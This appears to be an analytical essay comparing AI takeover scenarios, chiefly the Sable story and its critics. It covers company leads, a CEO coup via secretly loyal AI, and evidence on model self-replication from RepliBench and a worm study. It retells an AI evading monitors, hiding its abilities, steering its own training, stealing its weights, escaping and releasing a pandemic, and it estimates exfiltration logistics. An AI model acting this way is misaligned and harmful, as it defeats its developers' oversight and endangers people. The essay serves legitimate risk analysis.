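Sable has three abilities that earlier models lacked. It has long-term memory, so it can use what it learns in one task during later ones. It also thinks better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to 200,000 brains sharing their memories, rather than 200,000 people talking. Finally, Sable speaks English but reasons mostly in vectors, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*. Each of Sable's vectors is a list of 16,384 numbers.

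AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reprints the book's calculation of how much thinking this allows. Sable produces 100 vectors a second on each GPU, or about 1.15 trillion across all of them in 16 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares round this down to a trillion and calculate that a person thinking 200 words a minute, 16 hours a day, would need 14,000 years to think as many words. At 16 bits per number, a vector can also hold about 262,000 bits, nearly 16,000 times as many as a word-piece from a vocabulary of 100,000, though nobody knows how much of that space would carry meaning.

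According to SuperSummary, Sable puts about 13,000 threads of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its thinking. Within an hour its thoughts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring, which worked on earlier models, can no longer detect thoughts of escape. Sable realises that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions. It has no direct internet access, so it can't leave at once as HQU does in "Clippy". It influences the training that Galvanic will give it the next day, so that later copies will share its plan. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but decides not to, because a proof would attract too much attention. In the morning, the engineers are pleased to find a few modest theorems.

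### From corporate customers to the public

A few days later, large corporations begin running copies of Sable on their networks, and the copies start to coordinate. Because its developer sells the model, Sable has access to many organisations without having broken into any of them. But each copy depends on a customer who can switch it off, so Sable's first aim is to become independent.

Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways this could happen, including corporate spies and security flaws, but don't settle on one. They also don't specify how Sable obtains 2,000 GPUs, beyond some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from other people's server farms. An unmonitored copy of Sable runs on these GPUs and directs the other copies.

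The escaped copy has only 1% of the hardware that Sable had on its first night. At the book's rate of 100 vectors a second per GPU, the copy would need 67 days to do as much thinking as the original did in those 16 hours. Since Sable also thinks better on more machines, the copy should be less clever than the original that planned the escape. These limits make the copy's later caution easier to believe and give it a strong reason to acquire the rest of the world's GPUs.

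Sable can't safely train itself to be smarter, because training might change its goals, and it doesn't yet understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Galvanic has the same alignment problem. Agent-4 has it too, but solves it within months. Sable instead breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model meant for the public, with weights of its own design. Once Galvanic releases Sable-mini, Sable can study and influence ordinary people everywhere.

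Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams, and take remote freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to get through interviews. They supply criminal gangs with software and find a helper who installs robots in an isolated barn. Three months after that, Sable's main worry is that another company will build an AI as good as itself. It ruins rivals' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers, and puts small flaws in chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection.

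### The pandemic and the end

Sable doesn't kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to run the power stations and data centres. Readers of "Clippy" had objected that its AI kills the people it depends on, and Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by giving Sable a less direct plan. A version of Sable that specialises in biomedicine designs a disease, which spreads from a virology institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher there, and nobody suspects Sable. The disease seems like a mild cold but causes cancer about a month later.

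Each patient needs a personal cure, which Sable-mini can work out in about an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead, and so many jobs are vacant that nobody resists automation anymore. The cancers return a year later, and humanoid robots replace the workers who die.

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own mind well enough to rewrite itself without losing its goals. It does so repeatedly and becomes a superintelligence. It spends about a week developing microscopic factories that outdo the protein-making machinery of living cells, then uses them to make molecular machines that copy themselves. Its power plants multiply until their waste heat boils the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, though people might also die as a side effect.

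### Sable without the new abilities

AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute film. Its Sable is closer to today's language models than the book's is. It reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one large mind, and fine-tunes its own weights, so it doesn't have to influence Galvanic's training indirectly. The film also leaves out the long-term memory, mainly to keep the story simple. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough, and wasn't criticising the book's realism.

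The film supports this only in part, because removing one of Sable's abilities makes the plot rely more on something else. A model that reasons in words leaves a readable record, as Safer-1 does in *AI 2027*, so the film's Sable can succeed only if nobody reads the record in time or if the record leaves out the plan. Separate copies have to send each other messages, which someone could log. A Sable that fine-tunes itself needs permission to change its own weights, or a way to change them without permission, while in the book the engineers make the change for it.

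The three abilities make Sable both smarter and harder to monitor. The story could work without them if the company were less careful, but Yudkowsky and Soares already count Galvanic's carelessness among the weakest points of their version. Either version needs a model whose goals differ from its developer's and that can keep a long plan secret. The story contains no argument that training would produce such a model, so that claim depends on Part I.

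In its sources for the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* cites the scores of OpenAI's o1 on a puzzle test as an example of huge progress from a single run. The scores are some precedent for an abrupt gain in ability, but much weaker evidence that a model could begin a conspiracy on the same night.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Why did you pick this setup?* with "Because it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story in the near future because a later date would have forced them to invent more technology. In *Resources for Part II*, they note that a few choices, each plausible, are enough to make any particular path very unlikely.

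Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending, just as someone playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't say which moves it will make but can safely expect to lose. The website gives three other ways the story could start. In one, a breakthrough in learning or memory produces a far more general AI. In another, progress stalls for about a decade until someone finds a better algorithm. In the last, there is no breakthrough, and AIs slowly take over more of the economy until they could push people aside by working together. They think nearly all such paths lead to the same ending.

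Yudkowsky and Soares also deliberately made Sable's rise slow. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have taken the story straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. They consider this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. The ending includes molecular machines and boiling oceans. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the individual technologies as speculative, but Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence would come close to the limits of what physics allows.

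This is a good defence against a critic who attacks one detail, such as the fraud or the barn. Suppose Sable has ten independent ways to steal its weights, each with a 50% chance of working. All ten would fail only about once in a thousand attempts. But if there is only a 50% chance that training gives Sable a reason to escape, the chance of a takeover can't be higher than 50%, however many ways out it has. The three alternative openings don't solve this problem, because they differ in how AI becomes powerful but all assume that it has the wrong goals and that nobody stops it in time.

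Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is useful for finding hidden assumptions, but it is a poor way to compare probabilities. Detail makes a happy story as unlikely as an unhappy one, and a reader's failure to write a convincing happy story is weak evidence about how many happy futures there are.

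### The charge of unfalsifiability

If no detail of the story counts as a prediction, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) extend this complaint to the whole book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They would accept a test of the theory on the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, but they argue that it makes no predictions about those systems.

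Barnett and colleagues examined six pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer in their book's online material as signs of "alien drives". These include models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and rare. The Grok example supports them, since the chatbot named itself after a person. But people have done nearly everything at some time, so a theory of "human drives" would also fit almost any misbehaviour, which makes it about as hard to refute as the theory it is meant to replace.

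Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness, because its developer trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office is a poisoner. A poisoner might share food too, but they argue that nobody should take the suspicion seriously without specific evidence.

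The comparison with a colleague is unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues and very little of machines as clever as themselves, and because nobody has trained the colleague to be friendly. Still, a suspicion that no amount of good behaviour can reduce isn't worth much. The passages that Barnett and colleagues quote explain why friendliness is weak evidence of good motives, but not what stronger evidence would look like. Cotra's argument about Alex has a similar difficulty, but she at least proposed an experiment on whether early habits survive later training. Predictions that could be tested in this way would do much to answer the objection.

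Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception, and they expect trained models to depart from their training goals in the same way. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could only adjust genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every number in the model directly. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral and who predictably comes to agree.

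Much of the Sable story depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares or Barnett and colleagues are right about how training works. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Sable's urges to gain skills and avoid waste are side effects of training it to succeed, and that the strange preferences predicted in Part I grow from those urges. If training works more as Barnett and colleagues believe, Sable might spend the night working on mathematics.

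Their remaining objection is to the book's claim that people get only one try. The book argues that an AI strong enough to take over will do so if its goals are wrong, so every safeguard has to work the first time it matters. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between a harmless AI and an unstoppable one. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range in which people can notice and correct problems.

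### Does the plot depend on a sudden jump?

Sable hardly passes through a middle range. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, complained about this in his review on Astral Codex Ten, calling parallel scaling a "deus ex machina". It turns a story about many AIs improving over several years into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight, which is the point on which Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate worriers. Alexander argued that if they think such a technique is likely, they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't, he saw no reason to include it except to tilt the story in their favour.

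He also found the hacking, bioweapons and AI boyfriends needlessly dramatic. He thought people would hand the economy to an AI simply because it made money, as they do in *AI 2027*, so Sable wouldn't need to commit crimes to gain power. He isn't a neutral judge of that comparison, but he is probably right that each new twist gives a doubtful reader another reason to stop reading.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier wrote that the book is full of premises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain. She thought the most important was an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves until one exceeds all of humanity. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the story deliberately avoids an intelligence explosion, since Sable can't improve itself much until it controls the planet. The colleague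 added that people have only one try because failure would kill everyone, whether or not the final AI resembles earlier ones. Practice on weaker systems helps, but even someone with plenty of spacecraft experience would get only one chance to deflect an asteroid about to hit.

Collier accepted in the comments that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong term, but still thought the story required a radical break between Sable and every earlier model. She argued that if Sable only does more of what models such as OpenAI's o1 already did, studying those models should help to contain it. She also doubted that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the necessary biological work would take many slow experiments, however clever the designer.

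Another commenter accused Collier of misreading the story. Earlier models in the book had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them. The engineers designed Sable to reason in vectors, so it doesn't invent this ability overnight. The story also has three technical advances, while Collier had counted one, and the commenter thought the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would sound much the same if someone described it this way.

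The commenter is right that even steady progress includes a first successful escape, which will look sudden when it happens. But the number of failed attempts before it, and what the developer learns from them, matter more. Galvanic's safeguards work on all its earlier models and then fail on Sable within an hour. If the company had first run Sable on 2,000 GPUs, then on 20,000, it might have caught a weaker version starting to think in ways its monitors couldn't follow. One defender of the book agreed that Galvanic would do smaller runs first, but expected it to go on to the large one anyway. That may well be true of a real company, but the disaster would then result from the company's decisions, and parallel scaling would matter much less.

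Collier's other main complaint was about the book's certainty. She would have agreed that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she rejected the title's claim that everyone will. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose short review 80,000 Hours lists among the critiques, also thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but far from certain, and puts it somewhere between 1% and 40%. He favours many partial measures, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard almost anything short of a ban as hopeless. Alexander puts the chance of doom below 25%. All three reviewers are worried about AI, but they can't tell how worried to be from the story of Sable alone.

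### A world that stands still

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website *Lawfare*, pointed out that the world around Sable changes very little. In his account, Galvanic has an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet does no real safety testing. Hundreds of corporate customers start using the AI without asking questions, and there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies that detect Sable's attacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thought these assumptions unrealistic in 2025 and seriously implausible in a world with an AI like Sable. His criticism is fair, except that he is a little hard on Galvanic, which does train its models not to escape and does monitor them.

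Kraus also argued that Sable could fail at several points in the plot. Better security might prevent the theft of the weights, stricter biology laboratories might prevent the plague, and cheap language models could monitor larger ones for suspicious behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares address this kind of objection in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. They hope the world would be better prepared, but doubt that it would help. They think even an enormous effort to secure the internet and the laboratories that make DNA would probably fail against a superintelligence, which could found a religion, buy robots and build its own laboratory, or find a way nobody has thought of.

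This answer doesn't fit the story very well, because Sable becomes a superintelligence only after three years. Until then, by its creators' design, it has limited hardware, can't improve itself much, and relies largely on theft, fraud, bribery and hacking. Banks, police forces and security teams already work against all of these, sometimes successfully. The slow pace makes the story easier to believe, but it also gives people years to catch Sable with ordinary defences.

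Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that catching one Sable only delays a takeover. In their answer about Galvanic's carelessness, they argue that if companies keep building smarter AIs without knowing how to align them, one will eventually escape. They accept that extra time can matter, but only if people use it to change course. So they and Kraus disagree largely about whether people who had caught one Sable would build another.

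## Whether one company can stay far enough ahead

Sable sabotages other companies' training runs because a second AI of the same strength could ruin its plans. In most of the other scenarios the problem hardly comes up, since no rival company has anything nearly as strong when the dangerous AI appears. The lead has to last longer if the takeover is slower. Clippy needs about a week, while Sable takes three years to become a superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, almost three years pass between Agent-4's arrival and the end.

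### What a lead of two months is worth

The argument that a small lead can become decisive is that AI can multiply it. Suppose a company is L months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI makes its research m times as fast as normal, where m is called the progress multiplier. By the time a rival working at normal speed reaches the leader's starting point, the leader has made L × m months of normal progress.

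The table shows this calculation for a two-month lead. The last column also includes ordinary growth in computing power, which the multiplier leaves out.

| Multiplier | Months of progress in algorithms | Months of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 | 50 | 26 |

With a multiplier of 25, a two-month lead in algorithms becomes a lead of more than four years.

This assumes that the rival gets no help from AI, which is unlikely if it is only two months behind. If the rival has its own multiplier, f, a gap of two months' ordinary progress grows to 2 × m/f months. With the August 2027 multipliers from *AI 2027*, 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for its Chinese rival DeepCent, the gap grows to five months instead of 50.

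If a company's speed depends only on how good its AI is, a rival two months behind goes through the same acceleration and stays exactly two months behind, however fast both are moving. Two months may be the difference between an AI that is a good programmer and a superintelligence, but the rival gets its own superintelligence two months after the leader unless somebody prevents it. That leaves two months for the leading AI to act, or for its developer to do something about the competition.

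### What holds the multiplier down

Some research can't be hurried. For example, testing whether a training method works at full scale may require training a model for weeks. If a share s of the original research time can't be shortened and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of a, research as a whole becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/a) times as fast. With s at 20% and a at 100, the result is 4.8, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it above 5. For research to become 25 times as fast, s must be below 4%.

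The share isn't fixed, since a clever AI might design experiments that take less time or find ways to skip some. Still, several critics think such limits will persist. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI, and so on), quotes Matthew Barnett, a critic of the Sable book, on "data and compute bottlenecks". *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural and would remain even if a company developed models faster. It adds that AI companies have strong incentives to deploy their systems across the economy. A company that needs customers will find it hard to keep its best model to itself for long, and rivals can study whatever it sells.

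A feedback loop also doesn't have to accelerate. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

### Has AI sped up AI research yet?

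Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI, which is speeding that work up. It adds that an AI able to design its own successor doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic knows its own laboratory best, but it also sells the AI it is describing. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

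Economists are still working out what such a speedup would lead to. In July, METR (2026) published comments by two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which goes through simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The two say that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. A company can truthfully report that AI helps it build AI even if each generation still takes as long to build as the one before.

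The best public evidence on the overall pace of progress comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Its table shows gains of 13.4 points in the eleven months before GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 12.5 points in the ten months after it. If AI had been speeding up research a lot by 2026, one might expect the score to have risen noticeably faster in the second period.

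That isn't conclusive. A straight line could hide a real speedup if a point on the index takes more work at 160 than at 140, and companies were also spending more on computing. But the line doesn't support a multiplier of even 5, let alone one near 25.

### How far ahead the leaders have been

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it, from February 2024 to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

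OpenAI often broke its own record, so the seven-week figure overstates how close the competition was. In the Epoch AI table of record-setting models, the leading company changed nine times over the same period, always between OpenAI and either Anthropic or Google. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between Anthropic's first record, in February 2024, and Anthropic's latest, in June 2026. Its longest lead in that time lasted 216 days, during which it replaced its own best model three times.

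The time a company spends in first place is also different from the size of its lead. L can be estimated by measuring how long another company took to match each OpenAI record. For the ten records OpenAI set between September 2024 and April 2026, this took between six weeks and seven months, with a median of about three and a half months, which is longer than AI Futures Project's estimate of zero to two months. Part of the difference arises because this method counts a rival as having caught up only when it equals the score. OpenAI's o3 went unmatched the longest, at seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in under three months, and a gap of 0.2 points is far smaller than the margin of error.

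Two companies were about level at the front, with others some months behind. An earlier Epoch AI table puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the later one puts Claude Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. At the same rate, the best released model from the Chinese company Moonshot was about four and a half months behind Claude Fable 5 at the end of July 2026, and Google's best was nearly seven months behind.

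Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company's lead over everyone else can't be larger than its lead over the best of these models. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in its earlier study. That figure counts an open model as having caught up when it might plausibly be as good. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

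### Models the public hasn't seen

All of these figures depend on release dates, but the scenarios are mostly about models that a company uses before releasing them. As Epoch AI points out, the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how a public index can leave outsiders unsure which company is ahead. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The table behind Epoch AI's count of leading models lists an early version of Mythos but gives it no score. So when GPT-5.5 Pro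 took first place in April, outsiders couldn't tell from the index whether Anthropic already had a better model.

Anyone who knows how long each company keeps its models back before release can work out the leader's hidden lead. Suppose the leader releases a model six weeks before a rival releases an equal one. If the leader had already used its model internally for four months and the rival for one, the real lead would be four and a half months. If both had waited four months, the real lead would be six weeks. Secrecy therefore makes a company's lead larger than release dates suggest only if the company keeps its models back longer than its rivals do. OpenBrain does so in *AI 2027*, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

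### How rivals catch up

Theft can cut a lead to almost nothing overnight, but a thief with too few chips, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, soon falls behind again.

Imitation is slower but legal, and rivals can start as soon as they know something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model that scored higher than either and was free to download. Rivals may also train a model on the answers of a better one. Neither method helps much against a company that keeps its best work secret and sells only older models.

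Yudkowsky and Soares expect a different kind of lead, one that comes from a sudden jump. A company that makes an unexpected leap will have no equal for a while, which helps explain why the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says the story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic." The book compares such a leap to the news of the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 when it defends the idea that Sable could have gone straight to superintelligence.

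The atomic bomb took most of the world by surprise, but it is a weaker example of a lasting lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, with help from spies. The United States did not take over the world in those four years, though a bomb can't do research on better bombs, as an AI might on better AI. Nothing in the record since 2024 looks like such a leap. The largest gain on the index from one leading model to the next was 6.6 points, which came with the first reasoning models and equals less than six months of progress at the present rate. That record is short, and it is weak evidence against an event that would happen only once.

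### A chief executive who removes the competition

A leading company doesn't have to stay ahead of its rivals if it can get rid of them. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) uses the dates and speeds of *AI 2027* but gives the power to a person. The chief executive of OpenBrain secretly has the AI trained to serve him, and it does what it was trained to do.

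In July 2027, the head of the company fears that the government will take it away from him. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. The following month, under the pretext of investigating spies, he gets a few submissive employees to grant him the access he lacks, and switches off some of the monitoring. Copies of his Agent-3 then alter the training data so that Agent-4 will be loyal to him while appearing to follow the company's rules. When the government sets up an oversight committee later that year, Agent-4 is already loyal to him, and it passes that loyalty on to Agent-5.

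OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and in early 2028 the chief executive decides to eliminate them as competitors. Their AIs compete for influence, and one of them might notice if Agent-5 does much in public. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the President to combine all American computing power in a single project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rival executives, who distrust OpenBrain's chief, demand that their own AIs examine Agent-5 first. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognises the tests, hides its loyalties from the weaker AIs and hacks their equipment. It later helps an ally of the chief executive win the presidency, but the chief executive holds the real power.

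AI Futures Project lists four assumptions that this story requires: that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company and one country have a "commanding lead", and that the chief executive wants power. It accepts that if several teams keep pace with each other, it becomes harder for any one group to act against the government and the public. Members of the project put the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator this way at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over.

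The size of OpenBrain's lead is realistic, since other companies typically took about three and a half months to match OpenAI's records. Whether that lead is enough is less clear. It has to last from the secret training in August 2027 until the President's order in 2028, and rivals' tools have to be too weak to examine Agent-5 throughout that time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Kastner draws on, supports him on the second point, arguing that secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect, especially if the project has a large technical lead. If a rival had been only a few weeks behind, the tests in the story might have given a different result.

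Kastner suggests two other ways to remove a rival. OpenBrain could use the revenue from its better AI to outbid everyone for new chips, which would bring in more revenue to buy more chips. Agent-5 might also hack the other companies' AIs and make them loyal too, though he isn't sure this is feasible, because strong AI may help defenders more than attackers. The President's order is the fastest of the three methods, but it depends on a political decision, so a government that wanted several competing companies could refuse.

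In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that the hidden manipulation would achieve so much. The reader guessed that it could raise the odds of a dictatorship at most tenfold, and thought the starting odds were so low that success would still be unlikely. The reader also admitted knowing little about how easily social media can shift political power.

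### Would several equal AIs protect anyone?

A commenter on Kastner's story asks for a version with two or three companies of roughly equal ability, only some of which have power-hungry leaders. A reader of the Sable story has written something similar, in which Galvanic has a competitor called Apex that is always slightly behind. When Apex hears about Galvanic's big training run, its board drops three months of planned safety work and runs its own model, Able, for 48 hours on 180,000 chips.

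Able frees itself from its restrictions, breaks into Galvanic's network and reads Sable's report. Sable is holding back because it doesn't know how to build a successor that shares its goals. Able feeds Sable false data to keep it worrying. Sable notices the intrusion and watches without telling anyone, then gives up its own plans and hides inside the infrastructure Able builds. Able ends up ruling the world fairly kindly, locks Sable in a simulation, and forbids people to build another AI.

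The technology is much wilder than in the original, with a two-metre robot assembling itself from office air in 20 seconds. The scenario also takes the multiplication to its limit. Able experiences its 48 hours as 10,000 years, so a head start of one hour would be worth about 200 years of thought, and no two companies would stay equal for long. The events before Able wakes up are more believable, because having a rival makes Apex less careful.

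Each additional company is another chance to build either a misaligned AI or an aligned one. Suppose three companies build equally strong AIs, and each AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is misaligned and a 12.5% chance that all three are. If all three companies use the same training method and it either works or doesn't, both chances are 50%. Three companies are therefore safer than one only if an aligned AI can stop a misaligned one of the same strength, and if the companies don't all make the same mistake. Neither condition is certain, and the second is less likely if companies copy each other's methods.

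If all of the AIs are misaligned, they might still expose each other, since each wants the world for its own purposes and exposing a competitor is an easy way to get rid of it. But they could get more by taking over together and sharing control. Suppose an AI expects to get 5% of what it wants while people are in charge, 50% if a joint takeover succeeds, and 0% if it fails. It gains from joining if the chance of success is above 10%. If people would reward an informer with 20%, the chance has to be above 40%.

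The AIs would also need a way to make each other keep the bargain. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do this by building a joint successor that serves them both. People often fail to enforce treaties with inspections, but AIs that can read each other's code might do better. However, an AI that could take over by hiding its loyalties from an examiner could presumably also hide them from a partner, which may make a deal harder to trust.

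A warning from a rival AI helps only if someone believes it. In Kastner's story, the other chief executives are right to suspect Agent-5, but officials think they are just envious.

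## Whether a model could keep itself running on other people's computers

Part of a company's lead is its data centres, and a model that leaks out leaves those behind. To keep running, it has to copy itself out of the company, find and pay for other computers, and survive attempts to remove it. Clippy does all this within a week, while Sable takes months. Both stories give enough figures to check how hard many of these steps would be.

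### How long the copying takes

The table's transfer times assume a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is fast for an office and transfers a gigabyte in eight seconds. The table also shows how many chips with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, it takes just to hold a model's weights, and what renting them would cost at an assumed $2 to $3 an hour each.

| Model | Size of the weights | Copying time | Chips to hold one copy | Rent for a year |
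|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized open-weight model | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2 | $35,000–53,000 |
| Sable | 8 TB | 18 hours | 100 | $1.8–2.6 million |
| Clippy | 50 TB | 4.6 days | 625 | $11–16 million |

At this speed, most of the week in Gwern's story would be over before Clippy finished copying itself. To finish within half a day, Clippy would need a connection of just over 9 gigabits per second, and the server behind a badly built website would have to receive data that fast and have 50 TB of free storage.

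Sable is in less of a hurry. If it used only 1% of the connection's capacity, to look like ordinary traffic, the copy would take 74 days. A developer can also slow the copy by blocking all unexplained outgoing traffic above 100 GB a day. Moving 8 TB out would then take 80 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

### Paying for computers, or not paying

Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost $35–53 million a year, or roughly $96,000–144,000 a day. It would be hard to steal that much every day without a bank or cloud provider asking questions. But Sable could start with the 100 chips that hold one copy, for about $5,000–7,000 a day, and expand from there.

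Clippy's spending is much harder to believe. At the same prices, $50 million an hour would rent 17–25 million chips, about 80 to 125 times as many as Galvanic uses for Sable's overnight run. A buyer spending that much would run out of chips to rent long before it ran out of money, and prices would rise as it rented more.

A small model costs much less to run. Two chips cost about as much per year as one person might earn, so a model that could do a single remote job could cover that cost.

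A model might also avoid paying for computers by running on hacked ones. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a computer worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine) that uses open-weight language models to plan its attacks. It runs these models on the machines it has already infected. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the result a "persistent, self-sufficient virus" in his newsletter, *Import AI 467* (2026). The researchers tested the worm on a closed network. They built it to spread, so the experiment is evidence about what criminals could do with an open model, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would try this by itself.

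In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of much weaker hardware. Its researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for $55 each, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across the boxes, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 23 a minute.

Criminals have already hijacked such boxes in large numbers. A botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf infected about two million, enough to run some 133,000 copies of the model at 15 boxes per copy. But volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, puts their combined computing power at no more than about 40 H100 GPUs, which anyone could rent for around $100 an hour.

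This is a problem for the Clippy scenario, in which the AI runs on a billion hijacked devices. Gwern counts one data-centre chip as equal to at least eight ordinary devices, but it would take about 50,000 of these boxes to match one H100. A billion of them would match about 20,000 H100s, a tenth as many GPUs as Sable uses on its first night. Many of Clippy's devices would be faster than a cheap television box, and an H100 is faster than the chips Gwern had in mind, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between the two ratios.

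### From separate tasks to a whole replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the necessary skills one at a time. Its *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computers, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping control of those machines. In one task, a model signs up for a cloud account. In another, it has to get a file of weights past security measures of varying strength. AISI ran the tests in closed environments, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

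AISI tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would score about 50%. This measure is generous for an escape, because a real model might not get a second attempt if the first raised an alarm.

The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. None of them passed an identity check using a faked selfie and a matching identity card, though AISI expected better image generators to change this soon. They also struggled to get past the more realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that would keep running.

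Later results were higher. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They still did worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, partly because a model would have to complete several such steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that had to pass all 11 evaluations, with an independent 60% chance on each, would succeed about once in 280 attempts.

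Testing the skills separately can give good evidence that a model can't replicate, because failing any necessary task is enough to stop it. AISI does not claim that passing every task shows a model can replicate. Finding out whether a model can do all the tasks in a row requires a test in which it attempts the whole sequence.

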